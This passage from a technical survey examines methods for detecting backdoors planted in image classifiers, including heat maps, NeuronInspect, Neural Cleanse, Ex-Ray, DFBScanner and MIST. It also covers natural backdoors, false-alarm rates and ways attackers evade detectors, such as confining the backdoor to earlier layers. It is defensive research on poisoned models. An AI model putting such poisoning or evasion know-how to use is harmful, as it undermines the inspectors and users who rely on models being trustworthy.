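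Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, also tested whether explanations miss flaws. They trained models to rely on a planted signal and checked that the models did so. Like an inspector, the person using the explanations didn't know what the signal was. None of the three kinds of explanation they tried, including heat maps, was effective at detecting the unknown signal. Signals that are hard to see, such as a blurred background, were especially difficult to detect. Heat maps also sometimes suggested that a model relied on a spurious signal when it didn't.

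These signals differ somewhat from backdoors, whose triggers are missing from ordinary images. Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, tested heat maps on actual backdoors. They poisoned 36 classifiers with three network designs, all trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Half had one target class, and their trigger was a grey square 20, 40 or 60 pixels across. The other half had eight target classes, each with its own small trigger. Lin and colleagues stamped the triggers on 100 test images and made heat maps with seven methods.

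They drew a box around the bright part of each map and measured its overlap with the trigger, dividing the area the two shared by the total area they covered. Then they replaced everything inside the box with the original pixels and checked whether the classifier went back to the correct label. Averaging the results over the models gives:

| Method | Overlap, one target | Images corrected, one target | Images corrected, eight targets |
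|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.46 | 74% | 78% |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.49 | 73% | 63% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.31 | 60% | 68% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.51 | 74% | 66% |
| Occlusion: cover one area at a time | 0.37 | 58% | 87% |
| Feature ablation: alter groups of pixels | 0.40 | 71% | 82% |
| LIME: fit a simple model to many altered copies | 0.43 | 82% | 97% |

These methods often found enough of the trigger to disable it, but they seldom outlined it well. The overlap figures slightly understate how well the methods located the trigger, because the box has to enclose every bright area and one stray spot can make it much too large. An oversized box can also inflate the share of corrected images. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM's boxes corrected every image with a 20-pixel trigger in the corner, although the average overlap was only 0.16.

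The plain gradient worked especially poorly for large triggers on VGG-16. When the trigger was in the corner, the share of corrected images fell from 73% at 20 pixels to 45% at 40 and 24% at 60. The maps highlighted only the edges of the larger squares, so the repair left most of the trigger in place. Saturation would explain this, since slightly changing one pixel in the middle of a large grey square barely affects the model's output if the rest of the square already determines it.

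Lin and colleagues' task was much easier than NeuronInspect's, because every image contained the trigger. The same methods would probably do no better on clean images. LIME, which corrected the most images, would be of little use on clean ones. It covers parts of the image and measures how the output changes, so it could reveal an absent trigger only if the covering happened to resemble the trigger.

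### Unfaithful maps can still be useful

One could reply that a backdoor detector doesn't need faithful heat maps. Nobody has to look at NeuronInspect's maps or believe them, because the method only needs numbers that differ when there is a backdoor. Similarly, a doctor can use a fever to detect an infection without thinking that the fever caused it.

The argument is sound, but an unfaithful map could still help reveal a backdoor. The rectified rule can highlight a pixel because of a neuron that no possible brightness would switch on. This highlight is unfaithful, but it would be good evidence of a backdoor if poisoning tended to produce such neurons and ordinary training didn't. Even a perfectly faithful map could be useless for detection, because if a backdoored model behaves exactly like a clean one on and around every clean image, faithful maps of that behaviour will be the same for both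 models.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) applies similar reasoning to spurious correlations. It proposes a score for how well an explanation method can reveal a correlation the user doesn't already know about. Unlike Adebayo and colleagues (2022), it concludes that some explanations may be effective.

The reply works only if the maps depend on the weights that the backdoor changed. If a method gives the same map whatever the last layer contains, no statistic computed from the map can reveal a backdoor stored in that layer. The sanity checks are therefore relevant even to someone who doesn't care about faithfulness.

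The detector also needs something suitable to compare the maps with. Suppose poisoning made the maps of all classes 10% brighter. A detector trained on clean and poisoned models could detect this, as the SRI detectors do with other attributions. NeuronInspect could not, because it examines only one model and its anomaly index stays the same when every class's score rises by the same percentage. It needs the target class's maps to score lower than those of the other classes in the same model.

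Finally, the difference must be larger than the ordinary variation between classes and appear consistently across new datasets, networks and attacks. Huang and colleagues found such a difference on digits and traffic signs, but in TrojanZoo the target class's average score was not unusual for any of the eight attacks. An attacker can also train a model to give misleading explanations, so a difference found in ordinary backdoored models may be absent from one built to pass inspection.

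## Whether the odd class out is a poisoned class

Even if a backdoor affects a network on clean images and the heat maps show it, NeuronInspect must still infer that a class with an unusually low score is the attacker's target. This inference can fail because a poisoned model may have no class that stands out, and a clean model may have one for reasons unrelated to any attack.

### When the target doesn't stand out

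The comparison works best with one target class and many clean classes that have similar scores. The clean classes then show what is normal for the model, so the inspector doesn't need a second model. The comparison can also work with a few extra target classes, because a few extreme scores hardly move the median or the MAD.

This protection disappears abruptly once half of the classes are targets. In the made-up ten-class example below, target classes score in the low 20s and clean classes score around 50.

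| Targets | Scores | Median | MAD | Index of the lowest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20, 21, 22, 23, 49, 50, 51, 52, 53, 54 | 49.5 | 4 | 7.4 |
| 5 | 20, 21, 22, 23, 24, 50, 51, 52, 53, 54 | 37 | 15 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 20, 21, 22, 23, 24, 25, 51, 52, 53, 54 | 24.5 | 4 | 1.1 |

The rule flags all the targets when there are four, but nothing when there are five. With six, the clean classes become the outliers, but NeuronInspect does not flag them because their scores are high. If every class is a target, as in the *BadNets* attack that turned each digit into the next, the backdoor may lower all the scores by about the same amount, in which case the median falls with them and every index stays the same.

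In *UMD*, Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023) tested Neural Cleanse on networks with several targets. Neural Cleanse applies the same kind of outlier rule to the sizes of reconstructed triggers. On CIFAR-10, it flagged 55% of networks with one target but only 20% to 30% of those with two to ten. It also flagged four of the ten clean networks, so it seemed less likely to flag a network with several targets than a clean one, although the numbers are small. The outlier rule only partly explains these results. Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger that sends every other class to the same target, whereas each source class in these attacks had its own.

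With two classes, the comparison is useless because both always have an index of exactly 1. The median lies halfway between their scores, so each class's distance from it equals the MAD. With three classes, the MAD is the smaller of the two gaps between neighbouring scores, so the rule flags the lowest class if the lower gap is more than twice the upper one. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, this happens by chance in about 32% of clean models.

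Two-class models are common, for example in disease diagnosis. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022), in *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios*, proposed judging each class by itself. They take a clean image, search for a very small change that makes the network choose the other class, and apply the same change to other images from the first class. The share of those images that also switch, averaged over the starting images, is the expected transferability (ET). For two random images from the class,

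$$\text{ET} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(P_{\text{both}} - P_{\text{neither}}\right)$$

where $P_{\text{both}}$ is the probability that each image's change works on the other, and $P_{\text{neither}}$ is the probability that neither does. In a clean network, the smallest change usually suits only the image it was made for, so "neither" is more common and ET is below one half. In a poisoned network, something close to the trigger works on nearly every image, which pushes ET above one half.

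The cut-off of one half therefore doesn't depend on the other classes or on the dataset. In tests, the method detected the backdoor and identified every target class in 239 of 250 poisoned two-class networks. One of its two search procedures wrongly flagged 14 of 145 clean networks, and the other flagged none. However, the method requires a search for each image, the kind of work that NeuronInspect was meant to avoid.

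### How often chance alone raises an alarm

In a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the MAD is 0.6745 standard deviations, so Neural Cleanse multiplies it by 1.4826 to estimate the standard deviation. An index of 2 then means two standard deviations, and a clean class has a 2.3% chance of falling at least that far below the median. The formula that Huang and colleagues print leaves the MAD unscaled, so an index of 2 means only 1.35 standard deviations, and the chance rises to 8.9%.

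The inspector repeats this test for every class, and one alarm is enough to flag the model. If the scores of $K$ clean classes are independent and each has probability $q$ of falling below the cut-off, the probability of at least one alarm is

$$1-(1-q)^K$$

| | 10 classes | 43 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Clean models flagged at an index of 2, MAD scaled | 21% | 63% |
| Clean models flagged at an index of 2, MAD unscaled | 60% | 98% |
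| Cut-off needed to flag only 5% of clean models, MAD scaled | 2.57 | 3.04 |
| Cut-off needed to flag only 5% of clean models, MAD unscaled | 3.81 | 4.50 |

The last two rows use a formula from Xiang and colleagues, who recommend raising the cut-off with the number of scores $N$:

$$\theta = \Phi^{-1}\left((1-\beta)^{1/N}\right)$$

Here $\beta$ is the acceptable rate of false alarms and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. They point out that a cut-off of 2 would give the claimed 95% confidence only for a single score, and only if unusually high scores counted as outliers as well as low ones.

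Under a stricter cut-off, NeuronInspect's own results would depend on whether Huang and colleagues scaled the MAD. Its index for the 20 poisoned traffic-sign networks ranged from 3.04 to 4.03. If they didn't scale the MAD, the cut-off would be 4.50 and none of the networks would reach it. If they did, it would be 3.04 and all of them would reach it, though the weakest only just.

Real scores don't follow this calculation closely, however. The clean traffic-sign network had an index of 1.34. If this was the index of its lowest class and the MAD was unscaled, only about one in 6,000 networks with 43 independent normal scores would have no score further below the median. In the UMD tests, Neural Cleanse flagged one of ten clean traffic-sign networks, while the formula predicts 63%. On CIFAR-10, it flagged four of ten clean networks, which is roughly in line with the predicted 21% for so small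 a sample.

Results with many classes are even less consistent. For a face-recognition network with 1,283 classes, the formula predicts about 29 false alarms. In a poisoned version of the network, Neural Cleanse flagged 23 wrong classes along with the target, but it flagged none in the clean version.

The scores can't be negative, so a class can be no further below the median than the median itself, and its index can't exceed the median divided by the MAD. If the MAD is more than half the median, the rule can't flag any class, poisoned or clean. The shape of the distribution also matters, because scores with a long tail on the high side will produce fewer low alarms than normally distributed scores would, and a long tail on the low side will produce more.

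The scores aren't independent either. Several German traffic signs are speed limits that differ only in the number, and a network probably uses much the same neurons for all of them. Such classes may cross the cut-off together or not at all, so fewer clean models would have false alarms, but each of those would have more of them. With only ten classes, the MAD is also a rough estimate that tends to be slightly low, which makes false alarms more common. The only reliable way to find the false-alarm rate is to run the method on many clean models of the same kind, which an inspector with a single model can't do.

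### Weaknesses that nobody planted

Some of these alarms are caused by natural backdoors rather than chance. A natural backdoor works like a planted one, but the network learned it from ordinary data. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *EX-RAY*, found one in a clean ImageNet classifier they had downloaded. When they placed a 25-by-25-pixel patch in the corner of hummingbird photographs, the network classified 78% of them as juncos, another kind of bird. The patch looked like a junco's eye and beak.

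They found a similar problem in the traffic-sign models from round 2 of TrojAI. In one clean model, two classes were blue octagons that differed only in a small central symbol. ABS, which looks for neurons that favour one class, reconstructed a "trigger" that resembled the symbol. Both ABS and Neural Cleanse reported the model as poisoned. NeuronInspect is probably vulnerable to the same mistake, since a class that the network recognises by one small symbol should have a compact heat map.

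Liu and colleagues estimate that up to 40% of the 552 clean models in the round 2 training set had natural backdoors that were hard to tell from planted ones. Searching for larger triggers makes the problem worse. The planted polygons covered 85 to 3,200 pixels, but when ABS searched for triggers of up to 3,200 pixels, it flagged more than 400 of the clean models.

Natural backdoors also occur in models that weren't made for a competition. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports 315 of them in 56 normally trained models from the internet. Existing scanners found at most 65. Most of the 20 kinds of planted backdoor in the study had a natural counterpart.

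For the TrojAI final report, Reese and colleagues took each competing team's best detector and counted the clean test models that at least half of the teams got wrong. Over 12 rounds, they counted 126 of 1,730 clean models, or about 7%. The share was 4% to 14% in nine rounds and 3% or less in the other three. In round 2, it was only two of 72, so natural triggers that fool one scanner don't necessarily fool most of the best detectors.

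Reese and colleagues call these models candidates for natural vulnerabilities, because a model can be misjudged without having one. If four teams each misjudged 10% of clean models independently, two or more teams would misjudge about 5% of them. But some of the candidates had something in common. In round 4, they tended to have had stronger adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist small malicious changes to its inputs. In round 5, half were trained on the same one of 11 possible datasets, Amazon grocery reviews.

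The link with adversarial training is surprising because, according to Liu and colleagues, IARPA introduced it in round 3 partly to suppress natural triggers. Adversarial training may make clean models harder to judge for some other reason. But many other clean models with strong adversarial training were not hard to judge, and the pattern didn't appear in every round.

### Are planted triggers stronger?

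If planted triggers work more reliably than natural ones, an inspector could use that difference to tell them apart. TrojAI's evaluators tested this on the traffic-sign models from round 11. For both clean and poisoned models, they searched for patches that would make the model misclassify signs. They tried patches of three sizes, both on the sign and in the background. The small patches on the sign, which covered 5% to 15% of it, most closely matched the planted polygons.

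Some searches on poisoned models rediscovered the planted trigger. When the starting class had a planted trigger, 73% of the small patches on signs that worked more than 80% of the time led to the same wrong label as that trigger. After the evaluators removed the rediscovered triggers, clean and poisoned models had similar success rates. None of the remaining small patches on signs seems to have worked more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers almost always worked.

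Reese and colleagues conclude that natural weaknesses in these models are less severe than planted backdoors and didn't distort the competition's results. This is reasonable for round 11, but most of the teams had misjudged only one of its 108 clean models. It is little evidence about rounds 5 and 9, where the shares of candidates were 14% and 10%. The success rates of natural weaknesses and planted backdoors also overlap in practice, since the junco patch worked 78% of the time and some attackers may accept a trigger that works less often.

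Another experiment looked for weaknesses in features that already vary between images, such as the time of day. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that associates football pitches with schools. An adversary could build a pitch on a military base so that the model classifies satellite images of the base as a school. No one would have tampered with the model. To search for such features, the evaluators compared the model's error rate $p$ among $n$ images with a given feature to its error rate $p'$ among $n'$ images of the same class without it:

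$$S=\frac{p-p'}{\sqrt{p^*(1-p^*)\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{n'}\right)}}$$

where $p^*$ is the error rate for all the images together. They tried this on a model with 67% accuracy that sorted satellite images into about 60 kinds of place. For military facilities, the score for images taken between 8 and 9 in the morning was −14.3, so the error rate differed significantly from that at other times.

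This method also has a problem with repeated comparisons, because the evaluators chose the most extreme score from many possible time windows, but a value of 14 is too large for that to explain. A bigger limitation is that $S$ grows with the number of images, so a high value can reflect a real difference that is too small to exploit. The evaluators have not yet tested whether models with high scores cause more false alarms.

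### Checking what a trigger is made of

Ex-Ray, the method from Liu and colleagues, tries to separate planted backdoors from natural ones by the features in their triggers. It starts with a trigger, found by another scanner, that makes the network classify images of class $V$ as class $T$. If the trigger consists of the features that normally distinguish $T$ from $V$, such as a junco's beak, Ex-Ray treats the backdoor as natural.

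To find those features, Ex-Ray searches for the smallest set of neurons in a late layer that decides between the two classes. Let $g(x)$ be the outputs of that layer for image $x$, and let $h$ be the rest of the network. The mask $M$ has a value between 0 and 1 for each neuron. For an image $x_v$ from $V$ and an image $x_t$ from $T$, it must satisfy

$$h\big(g(x_v)\,M + g(x_t)(1-M)\big)=V, \qquad h\big(g(x_v)(1-M) + g(x_t)\,M\big)=T$$

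The image that supplies the values at the neurons in $M$ therefore determines the answer. Liu and colleagues require both equations because either gaining evidence for $T$ or losing evidence for $V$ can change a network's answer. Versions of Ex-Ray that used only one equation were less accurate on the TrojAI models.

Ex-Ray computes one mask, $M_1$, from ordinary images of the two classes, and another, $M_2$, from images of $V$ with and without the trigger. It calls the trigger natural if the masks overlap enough:

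$$\sum_i \min(M_{1,i}, M_{2,i}) > \beta \min\left(\sum_i M_{1,i},\ \sum_i M_{2,i}\right)$$

Suppose $M_1$ is (1, 1, 0, 0). If $M_2$ is (1, 0.5, 0, 0), the overlap is 1.5, which equals the sum of the smaller mask's entries, so the trigger is natural. If $M_2$ is (0, 0, 1, 1), there is no overlap and the trigger was probably planted. Because the search can pick different neurons that have the same effect, Ex-Ray also accepts a trigger as natural if each mask works in place of the other.

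Liu and colleagues ran ABS with generous size limits on the TrojAI training sets, so that it would miss few backdoors, and used Ex-Ray to filter its alarms:

| Models and trigger | Poisoned models caught, before → after | Clean models flagged, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Round 2, polygon | 254 → 198 of 276 | 218 → 19 of 552 |
| Round 2, photo filter | 260 → 204 of 276 | 293 → 32 of 552 |
| Round 3, polygon | 235 → 200 of 252 | 208 → 46 of 504 |
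| Round 3, photo filter | 213 → 149 of 252 | 334 → 39 of 504 |
| Round 4, polygon | 137 → 105 of 143 | 355 → 53 of 504 |
| Round 4, photo filter | 331 → 242 of 361 | 376 → 46 of 504 |

Ex-Ray removed most of the false alarms, but they remained for 3% to 11% of clean models. In round 3, it also dismissed 64 of the 213 real photo-filter backdoors that ABS had caught.

Ordinary explanation methods did worse than Ex-Ray at the same job. Liu and colleagues used several of them to find the neurons that mattered most for the target class and for images with the trigger, then compared the activity of those neurons. With DeepLift, one of these methods, only 78 real detections remained for the round 3 photo filters, along with 67 false alarms. They argue that an attribution shows what is important for one class, while Ex-Ray shows what is important for telling two classes apart. NeuronInspect's heat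 maps also show what is important for one class.

Ex-Ray's rule can also miss a planted backdoor. An attacker could make the trigger out of the target class's own features, and the overlap would then be large.

### Planted or natural: is there a difference to find?

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can tell a planted trigger from a natural feature. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of ImageNet's cats without changing the labels. The trained model was more likely to classify pictures of other things as "cat" when they contained a hat. A photo collection in which cats happened to wear hats could produce the same model without an attacker.

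They also describe weaknesses that require no change to the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ImageNet model classify the photograph as "tennis ball", and on CIFAR-10, antlers make a model more likely to predict "deer". A detector that reported every such feature would flag nearly all models, but if it ignored these features, it would miss attacks that use them.

The argument implies that every detector relies on assumptions and will fail when they are wrong, but not that detection is hopeless. Some defences assume that poisoned examples form their own group inside the network. Others assume that the trigger is small, or that poisoned examples don't help the model with clean ones. NeuronInspect assumes that the trigger is small, compact and in a fixed place, and that few classes are targets. A hat that moves with the cat's head violates the assumption about place.

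Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. Let $g(k)$ be how well a model does, on average, on examples with a certain feature when $k$ of its training examples have that feature. The feature's strength is the effect of adding one more:

$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k)$$

A model should do badly on the attacker's examples if it has never seen the trigger and well if it was trained on all of them, so $g$ must rise steeply somewhere in between. If another feature were stronger than the trigger, it would make a better backdoor, and a defender would have no reason to look for the trigger first.

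Under this assumption, they prove that their search would identify exactly the poisoned training examples, provided that a simpler model can predict each example's effect accurately enough. They tested a practical, approximate version on eight attacks on CIFAR-10, removing the 10% of examples with the highest scores (20% in one case) and retraining. Accuracy on images with the trigger rose from 11–76% to 83–85%, while accuracy on clean images fell by about two to three percentage points.

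The method requires the training data and 100,000 trained models for each attack, so a buyer can't use it. The assumption also failed at first in one experiment where 5% of the examples were poisoned. Each model was trained on a random half of the data, which already contained so many stamped images that adding one more made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was zero. Training each model on 30% of the data instead fixed this.

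Tao and colleagues call natural backdoors as dangerous as planted ones because an adversary can exploit both, so one could object that the distinction doesn't matter. Liu and colleagues argue that the two call for different responses. If two kinds of bird look alike, some confusion is unavoidable and the user can plan for it, but a planted backdoor is a reason to reject the model and distrust its supplier.

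Natural and planted backdoors can also differ in who can exploit them. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), which contains Goldwasser and colleagues' proof, notes that anyone may be able to find and use a natural weakness, while its planted backdoors work only for someone with a secret key. This difference doesn't help an inspector, because the backdoored model looks just like an honestly trained one. Language models can have natural backdoors too, usually from biases or accidental associations in their training text.

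### Why most alarms may be false

Suppose that an organisation inspects 10,000 models, of which 10 are poisoned, with a detector that catches 90% of poisoned models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Clean | about 500 | about 9,490 | 9,990 |

The detector raises about 509 alarms, of which 9 are real. A flagged model therefore has about a 1.8% chance of being poisoned, up from 0.1% before the inspection. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.09%, or one clean model in about 1,100. One of the ET search procedures raised no false alarms on 145 clean networks, but that is too few networks to establish such a low rate. If the inspector already had good reason to put the chance of poisoning at 50%, the same alarm would raise it to about 95%.

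Nobody knows how many models in circulation are poisoned, so the figure of 10 in 10,000 is only an illustration. An organisation could run a second detector with the same error rates on the 509 flagged models, which would leave about 33, 8 of them poisoned. But this assumes that the two detectors make mistakes independently, and a natural backdoor could easily fool both.

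## Other things to compare: rebuilt triggers, weights and learned signatures

An inspector who wants a second opinion on a flagged model needs a detector that measures something other than heat maps, so that it is likely to make different mistakes. Some detectors try to rebuild the trigger, some examine the model's weights or internal activity, and others learn from examples how poisoned models differ from clean ones. They can catch backdoors that NeuronInspect misses, but they need more resources, whether hours of computing time, an earlier version of the model, or a thousand other models for comparison.

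### Rebuilding the trigger

Neural Cleanse starts from the observation that a backdoor is a shortcut. Making a clean network classify every picture as a speed-limit sign normally takes large changes to the pictures. If "speed limit" is the target class of a backdoor, stamping on a small patch is enough. Wang and colleagues, who developed Neural Cleanse, write this as

$$\delta_t \le |T_t| \ll \min_{i \neq t} \delta_i$$

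Here $\delta_i$ is the size of the smallest single change that moves images of all other classes into class $i$, $t$ is the target class and $|T_t|$ is the size of the trigger. The first inequality must hold if the trigger works on every image, because the trigger is itself such a change. The second is an assumption that holds only if the attacker chooses a small trigger and the other classes are hard to reach.

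To estimate $\delta$ for a class $y$, Neural Cleanse adds a penalty on the size of the mask to the basic search for a mask $m$ and pattern $p$, and minimises

$$\sum_{x \in X} L\big(f(x(1-m)+p\,m),\; y\big) + \lambda \sum_{i,j} m_{i,j}$$

where $X$ is a set of clean images and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the search could simply cover each picture with a complete speed-limit sign. The mask can take any value between 0 and 1, so the search can shrink it gradually by following gradients. The program adjusts $\lambda$ as it goes, to keep the pattern working on more than 99% of the clean images.

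The inspector runs one search per class and applies the outlier rule to the mask sizes. In the original tests, all six poisoned networks had an anomaly index above 3, and their clean counterparts were all below 2. The rebuilt patterns did not always match the planted ones, however:

| Poisoned network | Size of planted trigger | Size of rebuilt trigger |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 16 | 12.0 |
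| German traffic signs | 16 | 14.7 |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 25 | 22.8 |
| Faces, 65 people | 576 | 171 |
| Faces, 2,622 people, square trigger | 3,481 | 311 |
| Faces, 2,622 people, watermark trigger | 3,598 | 574 |

In the first four networks, which had *BadNets* backdoors, the search put the pattern in the right place. In the last two, which had TrojanNN backdoors, it found a much smaller pattern somewhere else. TrojanNN uses a trigger designed to excite particular neurons, but many other patterns can excite the same neurons. The search therefore returns a pattern that activates the backdoor, but it may not be the attacker's trigger.

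### Using the rebuilt trigger for repair

A rebuilt trigger that works is more useful than the name of a suspect class, because a defender can train the network to ignore the trigger. Wang and colleagues took a clean sample of the training data, stamped the rebuilt trigger on a fifth of it, left the labels correct and trained each network for one more pass. This cut the success rate of the real triggers from at least 97% to at most 6.7%. Accuracy on clean images fell by 3.6 percentage points in the worst case and rose in several networks.

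The same extra training without the stamped images left the *BadNets* triggers working more than 93% of the time, so the rebuilt pattern was essential there. It mattered less for TrojanNN, where clean images alone cut the success rate of one trigger to 11% and the other to zero.

A rebuilt trigger that poorly matches the real one can mislead someone checking a repair. When the researchers pruned 30% of the neurons in a late layer of the network with the square trigger, the rebuilt trigger's success rate dropped to 10.1%, but the real trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. An inspector, who would have only the rebuilt trigger to test with, might conclude that the repair had mostly succeeded.

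This takes far longer than computing heat maps. For the network that recognises 1,283 people, each search took 14.6 seconds and the whole inspection 5.2 hours. For the largest networks, a full inspection could take 17 days. Much of the time goes on refining patterns for classes that are clearly not suspicious, so Wang and colleagues tried stopping all the searches early. They then completed them only for the 100 classes with the smallest masks and another 100 chosen at random to estimate the normal spread. This cut the inspection from 5.2 hours to 1.3 and still found the target.

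### Where the search breaks down

The largest trigger that Neural Cleanse can detect depends on the other classes. It detected triggers covering up to 18% of the image in the digit network and up to 39% in the 1,283-person network. With more classes, it usually takes a larger pattern to make the network assign every image to one clean class, so a large trigger still looks small by comparison.

A median-based outlier rule has to fail once half of the classes are backdoor targets, but it runs into trouble well before then. On traffic signs, detection became very difficult with more than eight targets out of 43. The searches still found the right pattern for every target, and all the targets had smaller masks than the clean classes, so only the outlier rule had failed. A cautious owner could skip that rule and train the network to ignore all 43 rebuilt patterns. When every class was a target,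 this reduced the triggers' average success rate to 2.83%.

If several triggers lead to the same target, one detection run finds only one of them. Wang and colleagues planted nine such triggers in a traffic-sign network and needed three rounds of detection and repair to bring every trigger's success rate below 5%.

A trigger that works only on stop signs is even harder to find, because there may be no small pattern that works on every image. The inspector has to search each pair of source and target classes separately, which with 43 classes means 1,806 searches instead of 43. At the speed Huang and colleagues measured for Neural Cleanse, this would take about six and a half hours instead of nine minutes.

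### Changing the search

Several later methods keep the idea of rebuilding a trigger but change how they look for it.

DeepInspect trains one generative network for all classes. Given a class label, the network produces a candidate trigger for that class. DeepInspect needs no clean images because it first reconstructs rough substitutes for the training data from the model's outputs, so someone who can only query the model can use it. In TrojanZoo, it was faster than Neural Cleanse but gave the target class a lower average index for all eight attacks.

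K-Arm is designed to reduce the running time. It is named after the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must decide how often to play each of several slot machines with unknown odds. K-Arm treats each class, or pair of classes, as a machine. It runs a few steps of every search, then continues mainly with those that look promising. This is similar to stopping early in Neural Cleanse, except that K-Arm keeps revising which searches to continue.

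TABOR tries to reduce false alarms by penalising patterns that change the network's answer but don't behave like triggers, such as scattered specks or patches that hide the sign. It also rewards compact patterns and borrows two checks from research on explanations. The network should still recognise the sign in a clean picture after the area of the supposed trigger is blacked out, and it should choose the target class when given only the trigger. SentiNet's inert patterns serve much the same purpose as the first check. In TrojanZoo, TABOR's scores were close to those of Neural Cleanse, but it took more than twice as long.

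ABS raises the output of one neuron while the network processes a clean image, and measures how the class scores change. If raising the same neuron sends many different images to one class, ABS searches for an input pattern that activates the neuron strongly, and tests whether the pattern works as a trigger. This narrows the search considerably, but ABS may miss a backdoor spread over many neurons, because no single neuron may have enough influence. Ordinary features can also pass the test, which is why ABS produced so many of the false alarms that Ex-Ray was used to filter.

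### Reading the final layer

Rebuilding a trigger means running the network thousands of times. DFBScanner never runs it. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, look only at the last layer, which computes the score of each class $c$ from the network's internal features $g(x)$, using a list of weights $w_c$ and a constant, the bias. On a poisoned image $\hat{x}$ with target $t$, one step of training changes the target's weights by

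$$\Delta w_t = \eta\,(1 - P_t)\, g(\hat{x})$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $P_t$ is the probability the network currently gives the target. Each poisoned image therefore pulls $w_t$ towards the features of images with the trigger. In many networks this leaves the target with a higher average weight than the other classes.

An earlier detector, DQ, checked only that average. In tests by Yu and colleagues, it caught 64% of poisoned models and flagged 11% of clean ones. The trace a backdoor leaves depends on the attack and the network's design. In one poisoned network, the target class's weights looked ordinary but its bias was the highest of any class. In others, only the shape of the weight distribution had changed.

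DFBScanner therefore calculates 12 quantities for each class, including the mean and variance of its weights, their overall size, the bias, and how far the class's weights point away from those of the other classes. It also compares each quantity across classes in four ways, such as the number of standard deviations from the mean. The 12 quantities, 48 comparisons and two further measures that combine weights and biases make 62 indicators, which DFBScanner averages to give each class one score.

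Up to this point the method resembles NeuronInspect with different measurements. But NeuronInspect compares classes within one model, whereas DFBScanner compares the whole list of class scores $s$ with the average list $\bar{s}$ from clean models of the same design, trained on the same task. It reports a backdoor if their cosine similarity is too low:

$$\frac{\sum_i s_i \bar{s}_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i s_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i \bar{s}_i^2}} < \lambda$$

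The printed formula omits the square roots, presumably by mistake. The class with the highest score is the suspected target. Because DFBScanner compares the model with other models, it can work even when every class is a target. It detected all 120 models with this kind of backdoor, which would be difficult for any method that looks for one odd class.

On a set of 1,200 poisoned and 210 clean image classifiers, the version tuned to each network design caught 97.17% of the poisoned models and wrongly flagged 0.95% of the clean ones. It took about a millisecond per model on an ordinary processor, not counting the time to load the weights. On the full set of 4,320 poisoned and 382 clean models, it caught 97.22% of the poisoned models and wrongly flagged 16 of the clean ones (4.19%). It did worst on a small network with six convolutional layers trained on CIFAR-10, where it caught 66% of the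 poisoned models.

The rival methods did much worse on the smaller set. Neural Cleanse caught about 58% of poisoned models and flagged 14% of clean ones. (The table gives a total of 45%, but its results for the four datasets add up to 58%.) MM-BD, which searches for the largest margin, caught 39% of poisoned models and flagged 21% of clean ones, even though Yu and colleagues had re-tuned its threshold for each kind of network. Its developers had reported far better figures, and Yu and colleagues suggest that the original tests covered too few network designs. This weakens the case for using MM-BD on unfamiliar models without adjustment.

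DFBScanner needs no images at inspection time, but its speed and accuracy depend on work done beforehand. Yu and colleagues trained 160 clean and 864 poisoned models of the same kinds as those it inspects in order to choose its indicators and set its thresholds. A company buying one unusual model could not easily train such a set.

A platform that hosts many similar models is better placed to find poisoned ones because it can compare the models with each other. In another test, Yu and colleagues dropped the reference average and the preset threshold, mixed a few poisoned models in with clean ones, and looked for models that differed from the rest. In the largest version of this test, they caught 51 of 54 poisoned models and flagged none of the 382 clean ones.

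An attacker who knows about DFBScanner can evade it by training a clean model, freezing its last layer and planting the backdoor in the earlier layers. Against this attack, it caught only 11.7% of poisoned models on CIFAR-10 and 2.5% on traffic signs. The evasion lowers ordinary accuracy by two to three percentage points and the trigger's success rate by eight to nine, which many attackers would probably accept.

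### Comparing an update with the previous version

For a company that keeps retraining its own model, the previous version is a better reference than a collection of similar models. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* uses that version in a method called MIST, which treats inspection like software regression testing, where engineers check whether an update has changed something it shouldn't have.

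MIST feeds clean test images to the old and new versions of a model and records the activity in the last convolutional layer. For each predicted class, it makes a histogram of this activity, called a spectrum, and measures how far the histogram has moved between versions. It compares histograms rather than individual neurons because individual neurons can change a lot between two training runs on the same data. With ten classes, an update produces a list of ten distances, $d$.

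To learn what a normal update looks like, MIST splits the trusted training data in half, trains a model on one half and updates it with the other. It does this 15 times with different splits. The average list $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much the distances vary and how they vary together, then serve as the standard for a new update:

$$D^2 = (d-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(d-\mu)$$

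A shift of a given size counts more if that class normally moves very little. With ten classes, MIST flags the update if $D^2$ is above about 29.6. In theory, only one clean update in a thousand should exceed this threshold.

Across four image datasets and eight attacks, MIST classified 95% of updates correctly on average, compared with 73% for ABS and 64% for Neural Cleanse. Its accuracy was 100% on traffic signs and 86% on photographs of faces. The comparison favours MIST because the other methods had no earlier version of the model, but it shows how much a trusted earlier version helps. MIST also doesn't require assumptions about what triggers look like.

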